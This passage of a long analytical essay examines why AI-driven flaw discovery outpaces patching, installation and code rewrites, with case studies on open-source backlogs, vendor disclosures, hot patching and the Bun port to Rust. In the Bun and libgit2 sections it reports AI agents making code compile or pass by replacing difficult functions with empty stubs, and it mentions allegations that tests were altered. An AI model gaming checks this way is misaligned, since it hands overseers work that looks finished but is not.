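However, flaws reported recently cannot account for the whole gap. By 2 November, more than five months had passed since Anthropic reported the first 1,596 flaws. Even if all 629 known patches were for those flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them. The true share is probably lower, since some patches must have been for later reports. In May, Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covers only flaws already patched, which would leave out the slow ones.

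Anthropic calls human triage and review the "rate limiting step". At least 28,000 candidate flaws, about three quarters of the total, had gone neither to the outside firms nor to a maintainer. Anthropic could skip review, since reviewers confirm 94% of what they check, but that would shift the backlog to maintainers. If the same rate held, they would have to pick out about 1,700 false alarms as well as fix the real flaws, and some have already asked Anthropic to slow down. An AI reviewer could do some of the checking, but only if maintainers trusted its verdicts enough not to repeat the work.

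Some maintainers also ban AI-written code from their projects, and Google doesn't send those projects CodeMender's patches. Funding might give maintainers more human help, but for Project Glasswing, Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in usage credits for its models and only $4 million in donations to groups that work on securing open-source software. The credits can pay for finding flaws and writing patches, but they can't pay maintainers to review the results.

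### Companies that fix their own code

In May, Anthropic reported 97 patches in open-source projects and over 2,100 from three weeks of Claude Security, a tool companies use to scan their own code and generate fixes. The tool ran on Claude Opus 4.7, which is less capable at this work than Mythos Preview. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic sells the tool and did not report how serious the flaws were or how many proposed fixes the companies rejected. Still, greater capability can't explain why the weaker model led to more patches. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to ownership, since companies were fixing their own code while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

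A company that owns the code can skip several steps between finding a flaw and fixing it. Its programmers can look up what the code was meant to do, or ask the person who wrote it. They don't have to write a report that convinces a stranger or agree with an outsider on when to publish. The company can approve its own changes, and its managers can reassign staff to clear a backlog, whereas nobody can order volunteers to do so. More capable AI therefore helps these companies more directly, until their own review and testing become the bottleneck.

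Some large companies have moved quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. The security company Palo Alto Networks put more than five times its usual number of patches into one release. Many of Anthropic's partners now use Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before release, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

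Fixed release dates can still delay a finished patch. Microsoft publishes most of its fixes once a month and Oracle once a quarter, so a patch that just misses a date may wait for the next one unless the company treats it as an emergency. Flaws in shared components can also cause delays. The pump manufacturer can correct its own code, but for a shared component it has to wait for the maintainer to release a fix or maintain its own modified copy.

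### What happened at the largest vendors

In a November 2026 preprint, Mosk tested whether early access to Mythos Preview changed how many flaws large vendors disclosed and how quickly they fixed them. He compared 13 large US firms that had access, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, with 267 Chinese firms, such as Huawei and Lenovo, that could not use it because Anthropic bars Chinese-controlled companies from its models. He counted the flaws that became public each month in each firm's products, from six months before the April launch to six months after, and measured how much faster the count grew at the firms with access than at the Chinese firms.

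Their disclosures rose by about 120% relative to those of the Chinese firms, or about 36 more per firm each month, compared with a previous average of 29. Disclosures of flaws that could do the most damage rose by about 150%, so the firms were not just publishing trivial bugs. Disclosures of flaws that require an understanding of the program's purpose rose about as much as those of flaws that a crash can confirm. After the launch, the average firm's monthly disclosures of flaws found by its own staff rose from about four to 32.

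The size of the increase depends on which firms are used for comparison. It was only about 40% relative to 26 large firms outside China that did not have access at the launch, although that comparison ends in May because some of them may have gained access in June. Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules, which among other things forbid researchers to publish details before a fix is available, but Mosk found no sign that China had changed its disclosure policy around the launch. Both groups had other AI tools, so the study estimates the effect of adding one especially strong model rather than the effect of AI in general.

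Mosk looked for a slowdown in fixing at two points. He measured how quickly vendors fixed flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, which passes on outside researchers' findings and records when each vendor ships a fix. Relative to other vendors, the firms with access fixed these flaws no more slowly than before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Even before they had access, though, they fixed only 28% of these flaws within 90 days.

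He also timed Linux distributions, which package open-source software and its fixes for users. Their security teams had no access to Mythos Preview, yet they kept up with the extra disclosures. Their median time to ship a fix after a flaw became public stayed at one day. The share of flaws they fixed within 90 days did not fall detectably, though the data are consistent with a drop of up to about 11 percentage points.

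The results on attacks are less clear. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the 13 firms' disclosed flaws within a month of publication. That share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms, because the 13 firms were publishing many more flaws that attackers were not using. The number of exploited flaws did not change detectably, with the firms disclosing about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. Mosk calls the fall in the share suggestive, and his data cannot rule out a moderate rise or fall in the number of attacks. He found no evidence that attackers exploited the extra flaws, but those attackers did not have Mythos Preview.

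Some of the increase in flaw discovery may also have spread to other firms' code. Outside researchers who had previously searched only the 13 firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other vendors outside China. Mosk expects this shift to improve security more widely, but it could also add to the workload of vendors with fewer staff and weaker tools.

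### Why vendors kept up while volunteers fell behind

Anthropic counts open-source flaws from the moment a model suspects them, so its figures include the whole backlog. Mosk counts flaws when they become public, usually once a fix is ready, so a vendor could have thousands of unfixed flaws in a private queue without any of them appearing in his data.

There are signs of such a queue. Anthropic's roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, and most were still not public in late May. Mosk's estimates imply only about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. The difference does not measure the backlog, because the figures cover different groups and a company may fix a flaw in an online service without publishing anything. But Mosk suggests that fixing may be the bottleneck for the flaws that remain private.

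Counting only flaws that became public, the large vendors handled more than twice as many as before without slowing down. This is good evidence that a surge of AI findings need not overwhelm defenders. However, it comes from one preprint covering only large US firms that Anthropic chose, and the study has no data on when users installed the fixes. It is weak evidence on whether a small pump manufacturer could do the same, and the open-source counts suggest that many volunteer projects cannot.

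More capable AI could help volunteer maintainers by attaching a well-tested patch to every report, as CodeMender is meant to do. This would save them from writing the patch, which may be most of the effort for a difficult flaw. But they would still have to review it. A maintainer who has five free hours a week and needs an hour to review each patch can accept at most five a week, however many an AI system writes.

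## Installing fixes on running systems

Once a vendor or maintainer releases a patch, each organisation has to install it on its own machines, which takes several steps. The table lists these steps, assuming the organisation has given an AI agent access to its network and permission to make changes.

| Step | What an agent could do | What needs a pause in service or someone on site |
|---|---|---|
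| Find the machines that run the software | Search records, scan the network, compare version numbers | Find equipment that is switched off or disconnected |
| Test the patch with everything that depends on it | Build a copy of the system and run tests on it | Try the patch on real equipment, such as a spare pump |
| Schedule downtime | Find quiet hours, draft a plan, notify staff | Take the equipment out of use |
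| Install | Send the patch to each machine and run it | Visit devices that accept updates only through a cable |
| Restart | Send the command | Stop the service until the machine is running again |
| Check | Read error logs, run test transactions | Confirm physical behaviour, such as the dose a pump delivers |
| Undo if it fails | Restore the previous version | Repair machines that no longer start |

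An agent could do much of the desk work in the middle column, but somebody still has to approve the change, and the patch may have to wait for a quiet hour on the ward.

Finding the machines that need a fix is hard. In December 2021, a severe flaw became public in Log4j, a component that many programs use to record events. According to a post on Manchester Digital's website, many organisations knew they must be running it somewhere but didn't know where, and lost time studying their own systems and asking suppliers. Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust told Infosecurity Magazine that organisations still scan for vulnerabilities monthly or at best weekly, and in some cases quarterly. With monthly scans, an organisation learns of a new flaw about two weeks late on average. An agent that kept the records up to date could remove most of that delay, at least for equipment it can reach.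 Some old industrial controllers can crash when a scanner probes them, so their operators may not let an agent scan them.

Testing takes time because a patch can fix a flaw but break something else. For example, an infusion pump may get its dose limits from a hospital server. If the patch changes how the pump proves its identity, the server may refuse the connection. An agent could copy these systems and run thousands of tests overnight, but it would miss problems with anything the copy left out, such as an old pump model that nobody had recorded.

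### How long organisations took before the 2026 models

The broadest measurements come from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers the patching of known exploited vulnerabilities. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists these flaws because attackers have used them, so organisations have more reason to patch them than almost any others. Yet the more than 13,000 organisations studied fully patched only 26% of those on their systems in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to full patching rose from 32 days to 43.

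A flaw counts as fully patched when an organisation has patched every affected copy. Organisations had patched only some copies for 58% of the flaws, and none for 16%. Verizon acknowledges that some had sound reasons to leave certain copies unpatched. The 43-day figure presumably covers only the flaws that organisations finished patching, so it understates the delay for the rest.

The typical organisation also had more of these flaws to patch, 16 compared with 11 a year earlier. A separate dataset counts every copy of every flaw. Its total grew from 296 million in 2024 to 527 million in 2025, with about the same number of organisations. Four weeks after detection, 35% of the copies were still open in 2025, up from 27% in 2024. Those figures imply that organisations closed about 343 million copies within four weeks, up from 216 million, but still fell behind, like the team in the backlog example.

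The share of copies still open after a week hardly changed, staying between 60% and 70% in each year from 2022 to 2025. Verizon suggests that this may be a "speed of light" for patching, a limit that organisations cannot beat. The records come from the security company Qualys. Writing for Qualys in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi argues that the limit applies to any process with human triage, fixed maintenance windows and approvals, and concludes that organisations should let software patch autonomously. Qualys sells tools for this, and its records show when each copy was closed but not what delayed it. If he is right, though, organisations could raise the limit by changing their procedures.

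Verizon also found that, of the listed flaws with detectable attacks, attackers used nearly half almost every day, and that 80% of those flaws dated from before 2024. Defenders had typically had about two years to patch them. Faster discovery and better patch-writing would not have helped these defenders, because they already knew about the flaws.

The data run from October 2024 to November 2025, before Mythos Preview and the other 2026 models, so they give a baseline for installation but cannot show whether those models have changed it.

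Attackers have meanwhile become faster. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) cites an analysis of 3,549 flaws with known exploits, in which the median time from disclosure to a working exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 days in 2023 and zero in 2025. The drop is probably exaggerated, since a 2025 flaw that attackers first exploit in 2027 cannot be in the data yet. The analysis also leaves out the many flaws that nobody ever exploits. Even so, the median was already far below 43 days in 2023.

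### Automatic updates and hot patching

Most people's browsers and phones already update themselves. The software regularly checks the vendor's server for a new version, verifies a digital signature to confirm that the file comes from the vendor, and installs it in the background or overnight. The owner has usually agreed to this during set-up or left the default on. Vendors can do this because they control the whole product and can test it in the configurations most people use. Few other programs depend on a browser, so an update can break little else, and restarting the browser takes seconds. A failed update usually inconveniences only one person.

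A hospital server differs in nearly every respect. Dozens of programs may depend on it, the vendor has never seen that combination, and a restart interrupts everyone who uses it.

Hot patching fixes a program without restarting it. The vendor's tool changes the running program's instructions in memory rather than on disk, so the program uses the corrected code the next time it reaches the faulty part. This works best for small changes. If a fix alters how the program arranges its data, the running copy may not be able to switch over safely.

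Microsoft turned hot patching on by default in May 2026 for eligible Windows computers that organisations manage through its Autopatch service. Tulip (2026), in *Securing devices faster with hotpatch updates on by default*, says that administrators typically wait three to five days after installing an update before they force a restart. Four companies with 30,000 to 70,000 devices each told Microsoft that hot patching had halved the time they took to patch 90% of their devices, without changing any policies. Microsoft chose the companies and has an interest in the result, but the saving is plausible because hot patching removes the scheduled wait before a restart.

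Microsoft redesigned the patch to avoid the slow step, then changed the default so that administrators had to opt out rather than opt in. This is the kind of workaround for a limit that Amodei has in mind, though ordinary engineers found it without an AI agent. More capable AI might help vendors build hot patches for more products, but customers would still need suitable machines and would have to be willing to accept the change. Several administrators who replied to Tulip's post were uneasy about the change, and one reported that the first hot patch had failed on a Panasonic computer running its original factory image.

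Hot patching still requires some restarts. Microsoft's *Plan for Change* schedules them for January, April, July and October, when each computer has to load a fresh version for later hot patches to build on. Microsoft added another in June 2026, according to its *Hotpatch-enabled devices will restart after installing the June 2026 Windows update* (2026). Five restarts a year are manageable for an office but might be too many for a factory that stops once a year.

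In May 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) urged organisations to use both methods. Ollie Whitehouse, its chief technology officer, warned of a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI exposes flaws that had built up over years. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he advised organisations to start with internet-facing systems and work inwards, to turn on hot patching where it would not disrupt services, and to turn on automatic updates, including on embedded devices. Where neither is possible, he advised them to patch the riskiest flaws first. Computer Weekly adds that the NCSC wants organisations to plan for faster, more frequent and larger-scale updates, and to include their suppliers.

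The NCSC's earlier guidance, which The Stack summarises, allows five days for routine updates to internet-facing software and a week for operating systems and applications. Verizon's records suggest that most instances of even the most dangerous flaws take longer than that to fix.

### What a faulty update costs

Organisations have good reason to hesitate before letting updates install automatically. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which monitors Windows computers for attacks. Falcon runs deep inside Windows, so its failure crashed the whole computer. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed procedures.

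CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers that had already crashed kept crashing at startup before they could download the correction. Technicians had to start them in a recovery mode, often one at a time and in person, and delete the faulty file.

The update was a set of new instructions for recognising attacks, not a patch. CrowdStrike had checked the file automatically, but a bug in the checking program let it through. The company then sent it to all its customers at once, including those who had chosen to delay new versions of Falcon. It later promised to release such files in stages and to give customers more control over them.

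Much rarer faults also matter at this scale. If a patch fails on 0.1% of machines, 100,000 installations produce 100 failures. If the patch wave brings 20 such patches in a quarter, the total is 2,000 failures. Testing may not reveal the problem, since a test of one patch on 100 typical machines has only about a 10% chance of producing even one failure.

Releasing the patch in stages lets the vendor test it on more machines before everyone receives it. If the vendor sends the patch to 1,000 machines and then to another 10,000, it can expect one failure in the first group and ten in the second. If it notices the pattern and pauses there, the patch will have caused about 11 failures instead of 100. For a fault like CrowdStrike's, which crashes nearly every machine it reaches, pausing after the first group would limit the damage to about 1,000 machines instead of 100,000. Microsoft's Autopatch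 already releases updates in stages, and Petri's *Microsoft to Enable Hotpatch Security Updates by Default in Windows Autopatch* notes that it can also pause or reverse them.

Rollback, which means returning a machine to the previous software version, reduces the work of repairing the failures that remain. If each repair takes a technician two hours, 100 failures take 200 hours. If 95 of the machines can restore themselves, the other five take ten hours. To recover without a technician after a crash like CrowdStrike's, a machine has to keep a working copy of the old software and switch back to it when the new version won't start. The manufacturer has to build in this ability beforehand.

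Staging also has a price, because machines in the later groups stay exposed while they wait. The wait is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it allows:

chance of a fault that stops every machine × cost of an outage > share of waiting machines that attackers break into × cost of a break-in

For example, suppose one patch in 1,000 has such a fault, attackers break into one unpatched machine in 10,000 each day, and a break-in does five times as much harm as an outage. A one-day wait then prevents twice as much harm as it allows. If AI makes attackers ten times faster, the same wait allows five times as much harm as it prevents. But if the vendor cuts the wait to an hour, it prevents nearly five times as much harm as it allows, provided that the fault appears within that hour, as CrowdStrike's would have. AI could help by reading reports from thousands of machines to spot trouble within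 minutes, but monitoring during a short wait would miss a fault that appears only when the payroll runs at the end of the month.

### Equipment that is hard to patch

Automatic updates suit office computers better than much of the equipment that keeps people safe. A controller in a water treatment plant may run for years without a restart. Stopping it can stop the whole process, and some plants take days to start again, so operators often delay installing patches until the next planned shutdown.

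Spare equipment can allow fixes to be installed without interrupting service. A plant with two controllers can patch one while the other runs, and large websites routinely move users between servers so that they don't notice updates. A hospital with enough pumps could similarly rotate them through a workshop. An agent could work out how many spares are needed and plan the rotation, but the hospital would have to pay for them.

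Many medical devices run general-purpose software such as Windows. When Microsoft releases a patch, the hospital usually waits for the device's manufacturer to test and release it for that model, because a change that is harmless on an office computer might interfere with a dose or an alarm. AI could shorten this wait by speeding up the manufacturer's testing. Somebody would still need to take an infusion pump, for example, off the ward and confirm that it delivers the right amount of fluid.

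Embedded devices are small computers inside other products, such as door locks, cameras and electricity meters. Newer ones often update over a network, but some older ones accept new software only from a technician with a cable or a memory card. Updating 2,000 of these older devices at half an hour per visit would take one technician 1,000 hours, or about 25 working weeks. Hiring more technicians would shorten that time, but a more intelligent AI agent would not. An update that fails halfway can also leave a device unable to start, and the technician then has to visit again.

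There may be no patch for equipment that its vendor no longer supports. In *Addressing UK's technical debt is only way to secure country's digital future*, Lay, a director at the network supplier Cisco, cites a UK government review's estimate that 28% of central government systems run on outdated equipment. Outdated equipment is not always unsupported, so the share with no patches at all may be lower. The NCSC advises replacing unsupported equipment or getting it back under support. Its *Security Architecture Anti-patterns* also lists "the un-patchable system" as a design mistake, which helps people planning a new plant but not owners whose plant is already built.

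Defenders can sometimes protect a device without patching it, for instance by segmenting the network. Mayoral-Vilches put an AI defender on two consumer robots, a humanoid and a lawn mower, and it contained attacks that fully compromised the same machines when they were undefended. The test was small, and his company, Alias Robotics, makes the defender. This kind of defence could still be useful for devices that nobody can patch in time. But somebody would have to install it, and a hospital might reasonably want to know how a false alarm would affect a pump.

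### Agents that change live systems

An agent that installs patches has to leave everything else working. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) tests how well agents do a harder task, finding and fixing flaws on a live machine while another agent attacks it.

One study ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform for hacking contests. In each match, two teams received identical Linux machines that contained security flaws. Each team had one agent to defend its own machine and another to attack its opponent's. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025. The defenders had full control of their machines, while the attackers started with only a network address. A match lasted 15 minutes, and a team lost points whenever its services went down. With two teams per match, the study has 46 results for each role.

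| Result | Teams out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker broke into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw, and all services stayed available | 11 | 23.9% |
| As above, and no attacker got in | 7 | 15.2% |

The 54.3% is a share of teams, not of flaws. Nobody knew how many flaws the machines contained, so a defender that fixed one and missed five would count as a success.

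Defenders did significantly better than attackers on that loose measure. When they also had to keep every service available, their success rate no longer differed significantly from the attackers' 28.3%, and the same was true when they had to keep every attacker out as well. With only 46 results, the study could easily have missed a real difference in either direction, so it does not show that the two sides are equal.

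The defenders often broke things that had nothing to do with the flaw, for example by changing the settings for remote login or altering services that were not vulnerable. People sometimes had to redirect them. Twelve of the 23 matches were draws. In ten of the other 11, the teams had equal scores for attack, so the team with less downtime won.

In a more encouraging match, a defender found a service running in a debugging mode that would have let outsiders run commands. The defender saved a copy of the original file so the change could be undone, then removed the setting and restarted the service. Its team lost no points for downtime.

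The contest probably makes agents look worse at routine patching than they are. A hospital could give its agent a copy of the system to practise on, far more than 15 minutes, and permission to install only patches that the vendor had already tested. Today's models are also stronger than those in the contest. But the contest agents could restart services without asking anyone, and no patient depended on the result.

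Later tests show that agents still make mistakes with live systems. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, an April 2026 paper, pits AI attackers against AI defenders on simulated company networks. One defender detected the attack early but lost the advantage because it didn't change passwords, left the monitoring system on its default settings and locked itself out. Another changed the passwords but didn't secure the monitoring system that recorded the changes, so the attacker read the new passwords there. A smaller model that an organisation could run on its own hardware detected an attack faster than a leading model and made repairs that the leading model omitted. General capability alone evidently doesn't determine which agent is safe to trust with a network.

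No organisation appears to have published measured results from installing patches across its machines with AI agents in 2026. Abbasi recommends autonomous patching but gives no performance figures, and Mayoral-Vilches says that even the leading security agents work with people in the loop. The halved patching times at the four Microsoft customers came from hot patching rather than AI agents. A convincing trial would give agents to some departments and not others, then compare how long each took to patch all its machines and how many installations failed.

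## Rewriting old software

Patching works only if someone still writes patches and the owner can install them. If either condition fails, defenders can sometimes replace the old program with a safer one. A rewrite may also remove flaws that nobody has found yet, which would reduce the time defenders spend waiting for checks, fixes and installation. AI has made parts of this work much cheaper, so rewriting is one of the more promising ways to raise the adoption cap.

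Much old software is written in C, a 1970s language that leaves programmers to keep track of the memory their programs use. Mistakes can cause memory errors such as a use-after-free, where a program keeps using memory it has already given up. *The Great Refactor* (Bradley and Sastry, 2025), a proposal from the US think tank Institute for Progress, cites estimates that memory errors account for around 70% of vulnerabilities in programs written in C and its descendant C++.

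Rust is a newer language that prevents most of these mistakes. Its compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, rejects code that might misuse memory. The blog post *Humanity is stained by the sins of C* cites Google's report of a thousandfold reduction in memory vulnerabilities from using Rust in Android. But Rust can't check whether a program should have let somebody in or whether a dose limit is correct, so even a perfect translation would keep those flaws.

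Old software also limits defence in other ways. The people who wrote it may have retired without documenting what it does, so staff are afraid to change it. When a vendor no longer supports a product, customers may not have the source code they need to fix it themselves.

### The steps of a rewrite

Suppose a hospital wants to replace the old program that sends dose limits to its infusion pumps.

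1. *Recover what the program does.* Programmers read the code and ask pharmacists and nurses how they use it.
2. *Translate it.* They write a version in the new language.
3. *Show that old and new behave alike.* They compare the two versions' results.
4. *Move the data.* They convert the drug records to the new format and correct any that don't fit.
5. *Run both side by side.* The old program stays in charge while staff check the new one against it.
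6. *Switch over.* Staff connect the pumps to the new program and keep a way back.
7. *Retire the old system.* They archive its records and shut it down once nothing depends on it.

AI has most clearly shortened translation. It can also explain undocumented code, write tests and draft programs that convert data. It does less for the last three steps, because somebody must accept the risk of switching and some events happen only at certain times. If the hospital revises its drug list once a year, running the old and new software side by side for two months may not test a revision.

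### Bun's move to Rust

In May 2026, AI agents translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, from Zig to Rust in 11 days. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, a language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the project in detail. Sumner, who created Bun, works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, so he has an interest in making the project look good.

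Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with the model how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. The model turned the discussion into a guide, and agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, he set agents to work on all 1,448. He ran about 50 workflows, most of them loops in which one agent wrote code, at least two others looked for faults, and another fixed them. At the peak, 64 agents ran at once.

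None of the code worked at first, and the agents had to clear about 16,000 compiler errors before they could start on the failing tests. Sumner supervised throughout and usually changed the agents' instructions rather than fixing the code by hand. Early on, agents interfered with each other's files. Later, some got code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones. Sumner merged the new version once it passed every test on all six supported platforms.

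The translation cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, which would make the AI translation about 33 times faster.

Users had to wait until 20 August, 98 days after the merge, for the first stable release in Rust (Bun, 2026). If a hand-written version had needed the same 98 days after its year of translation, the whole project would have taken 463 days instead of 109, so AI made it about four times faster. This comparison is rough because the team also added many features before the release, and people could try preview versions much earlier. Anthropic's Claude Code had been running on the new version since June.

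The project also had unusual advantages. Bun's owner decided on the rewrite and could merge it without asking an outside maintainer. Sumner knew the old code very well. The tests, which make more than a million checks, were written in TypeScript rather than Zig, so they worked on both versions. No regulator had to approve the result, and the team had no decades-old customer records to convert. Users who disliked the new version could stay on the old one.

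### What went wrong after the merge

Sumner reports that the rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all of which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looked alike in the two languages but did different things. For example, one line checked a condition and also added a file to a list. Rust leaves the equivalent line out of the finished program, so the file was never added, although the code worked in the developers' test builds. In another case, agents left a placeholder that cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

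The rewrite did not remove all risk of memory errors either. About 4% of Bun's Rust code sits in blocks marked "unsafe", which permit operations the compiler can't check. Many of these blocks connect Bun to libraries that are still in C or C++. According to Random Chaos' *Bun Rust rewrite*, a bug report during the port showed that a mistake in such a block could cause a use-after-free even when all the code around it was ordinary, supposedly safe Rust.

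In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objects that Bun's tests had already missed many bugs in the old code, so passing them is a poor reason to trust a million new lines. He argues that programmers remove bugs mainly by spending time on them, which the team could have done in Zig. Kelley has fallen out with Sumner and is not neutral, but he is right about the tests, which did not catch the 19 regressions. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that critics have also claimed that developers changed some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, which does not rule out changes to them.

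On the other hand, the Rust version fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig release. In one test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 megabytes to 609. Prisma, an outside company, put the new version into production and found that it behaved better than the stable release under the conditions Prisma cared about. But Prisma warned that people still had to audit the unsafe code and review the translation.

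That review could take a long time. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, a complaint written just before the release, the user Piirainen lists missed release dates going back to 7 July and counts more than 5,000 proposed changes awaiting a decision. In the previous month, the project's bot had made 15,800 changes and Sumner had made 790. As with the patches sent to open-source maintainers, agents were producing code much faster than people could review it.

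### Translating other people's C

Sumner translated a program he had written himself, but defenders also need to replace code whose programmers left long ago. In 2024, DARPA launched a programme called TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust). DARPA (2024) noted that the US Department of Defense has long-lived systems that depend disproportionately on languages like C, and that the challenge had been to rewrite old code at a large enough scale. The goal, according to DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust*, is to produce Rust of the same quality and style that a skilled developer would write. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the results.

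Several teams are taking part. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025) reports that one team, from the universities of Wisconsin–Madison, California at Berkeley, Edinburgh and Illinois Urbana-Champaign, shares a $5 million award. The software company Galois leads another team, and explains that older automatic converters produce long-winded, unsafe Rust, while AI alone produces compiler errors and unpredictable mistakes. Both teams therefore aim to do more than convert the syntax.

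Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) provides some of the most useful measurements. Intel's tool works through a C program one function or data structure at a time, starting with those that the others depend on. A language model translates each piece, and the tool rejects any version that contains unsafe code or does not compile. The tool then connects the new piece to the remaining C and runs any available tests.

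The programme's evaluators supplied 80 C projects of 150 to 3,000 lines, chosen to include difficult uses of memory. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 73 of the translations passed all their tests, rising to 75 (94%) when the tool could retry after a failed test. With GPT-5.4, the totals were 63 and 70 (88%). Both models are behind the best available, so these rates will probably improve. But the projects were small, some had only one test, and experts had written the tests for this purpose.

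Arvinte and Cornelius also tried translating the command-line tool for libgit2, a library for tracking changes to files. The program has about 112,000 lines, and this time they withheld its tests during translation. The Rust version compiled without any unsafe code, but it did not behave like the original, and several commands crashed immediately. The model had left some file-handling functions empty, which the compiler could not detect as an error.

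The repair took one AI coding assistant, eight hours of a person's time and $6.50 in model fees. Afterwards, the official benchmark ran without crashing, and one command gave exactly the right output on a large real project. Eight hours is very little for a program of this size, but one command's correct output is weak evidence that the others work correctly.

These results make *The Great Refactor* look more feasible. In it, Bradley and Sastry propose rewriting widely used but under-resourced open-source libraries in Rust. daily.dev's *AI Code Transforms C to Rust for Safer Software*, a summary of an IEEE Spectrum article, gives the target as 100 million lines by 2030 for $100 million, or $1 a line. The model fees could be much lower, since they come to about 31 cents a line for Bun and two cents for Intel's first translation of the libgit2 tool, before repairs. Much of the money could therefore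 go to people who check, release and maintain the new libraries.

According to the same summary, AI tools can reliably translate programs of up to 5,000 lines with oversight. Bun was more than a hundred times that size, but few neglected libraries have tests as thorough as Bun's. Rust experts are also in limited supply, and a volunteer who knows only C may not want to maintain a Rust library. If the maintainers decline, the project would have to find new ones and persuade every program that uses the old library to switch. It could make switching easier by keeping the library's connections to other programs exactly the same. But Arvinte and Cornelius found that the connecting code often has to be unsafe, so the full benefit comes only when the surrounding programs move to Rust too.

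### Ways to show that two versions behave alike

The cheapest method is to run the same tests on both versions. Tests can miss anything their writers didn't think of, but AI can write more tests, even for programs that have few. Arvinte and Cornelius had Mythos Preview write tests for 68 C libraries from the DARPA set, at a median cost of $4.20 per library. On average, the tests exercised 88% of the branches, the points where a program can take one path or another. They worked as well as the experts' tests as feedback for a translator.

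Even a test suite that reaches every branch can miss a difference between a program and its translation. Suppose the original doubles the dose if a patient weighs over 100 kilograms, and the translation doubles it at exactly 100 as well. Tests with patients of 60 and 120 kilograms would reach both branches, and the two programs would give the same doses.

Defenders can also feed real inputs to the old and new versions and compare the results. This catches behaviour that nobody remembered to test, if it comes up during the comparison. If the two versions differ on a share p of inputs, the chance that n typical inputs reveal no difference is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives p of roughly 3/n. After three million matching payments, a bank can therefore be about 95% confident that fewer than one payment in a million would differ. If it handles ten million payments a month, up to ten a month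 could still go wrong. The calculation assumes that future payments resemble past ones, which may not hold at the end of the tax year. The bank also has to stop the new version from actually sending payments during the comparison, or customers will pay twice.

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input. Programmers describe the old and new versions in precise logic and prove that the descriptions always give the same result. AI may make such proofs easier to write, and a small program can check each step. However, the proof covers only what the descriptions include, so if they leave out timing, a pump might get the right dose limit too late. C also does not define what should happen after certain mistakes, such as reading past the end of a list. A proof may exclude those cases, even though the old program does something in each of them that its users may have come to depend on.

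Undocumented behaviour of this kind is the hardest part of a rewrite. Programmers have a rule of thumb, Hyrum's law, that once a program has enough users, everything it observably does will have somebody depending on it. Bun's old version ignored a stray final byte in some text, but the Rust version crashed on it, so the team restored the old behaviour. In a bank, whether to keep the old behaviour can be less obvious. COBOL, a business language from 1959 that many banks and governments still use, cuts off extra decimal places unless a programmer asks for rounding. Interest of £1.239 becomes £1.23, while a new system that rounds would pay £1.24. Across five million accounts, a penny each comes to £50,000 every time the bank pays interest.

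A capable AI system might find this difference in minutes. It can't tell from the code alone whether the bank promised customers the lower figure, whether the tax office's software relies on it, or whether it was always a mistake. Someone at the bank has to find out and decide which behaviour to keep. If there are thousands of such differences, these decisions could take longer than the translation.

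### Replacing a bank's COBOL system

Large companies hope to translate code very quickly. In December 2025, Galen Hunt of Microsoft advertised for an engineer to help remove all C and C++ from the company by 2030. The guiding goal was "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". Sumner's pace over 11 days would produce about 1.5 million lines in a month. But *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, which reprints Hunt's post, argues that fast translation won't make a difference to the old code behind taxes, payments and social security, which needs continuous attention and investment over decades.

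In 2008, Commonwealth Bank of Australia began replacing its old core banking system, the COBOL programs that keep accounts and record payments. It planned to spend A$580 million over four years, but the work took about five years and cost more than A$1 billion.

There appears to be no public breakdown of those five years, but the bank can have spent little of that time translating COBOL, because it bought a ready-made product from the software company SAP. Its programmers still had to adapt the product and connect it to cash machines, payment networks and the bank's other systems. Even if that programming had taken half of the five years, AI that did it instantly would have left two and a half years of other work.

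Any large organisation would have recognised much of the rest. The bank had to choose suppliers and agree contracts before the main work could start. It had to match old account records with the new system's categories, then move customers across in stages while both systems kept accurate balances. Branch staff had to learn new screens. AI could now help with nearly all of this, particularly the data. It could match fields, write the conversion programs and flag customers whose records showed two different dates of birth. But somebody would have to ask each customer which date was right, and the bank would still want to see each stage work before it moved more accounts.

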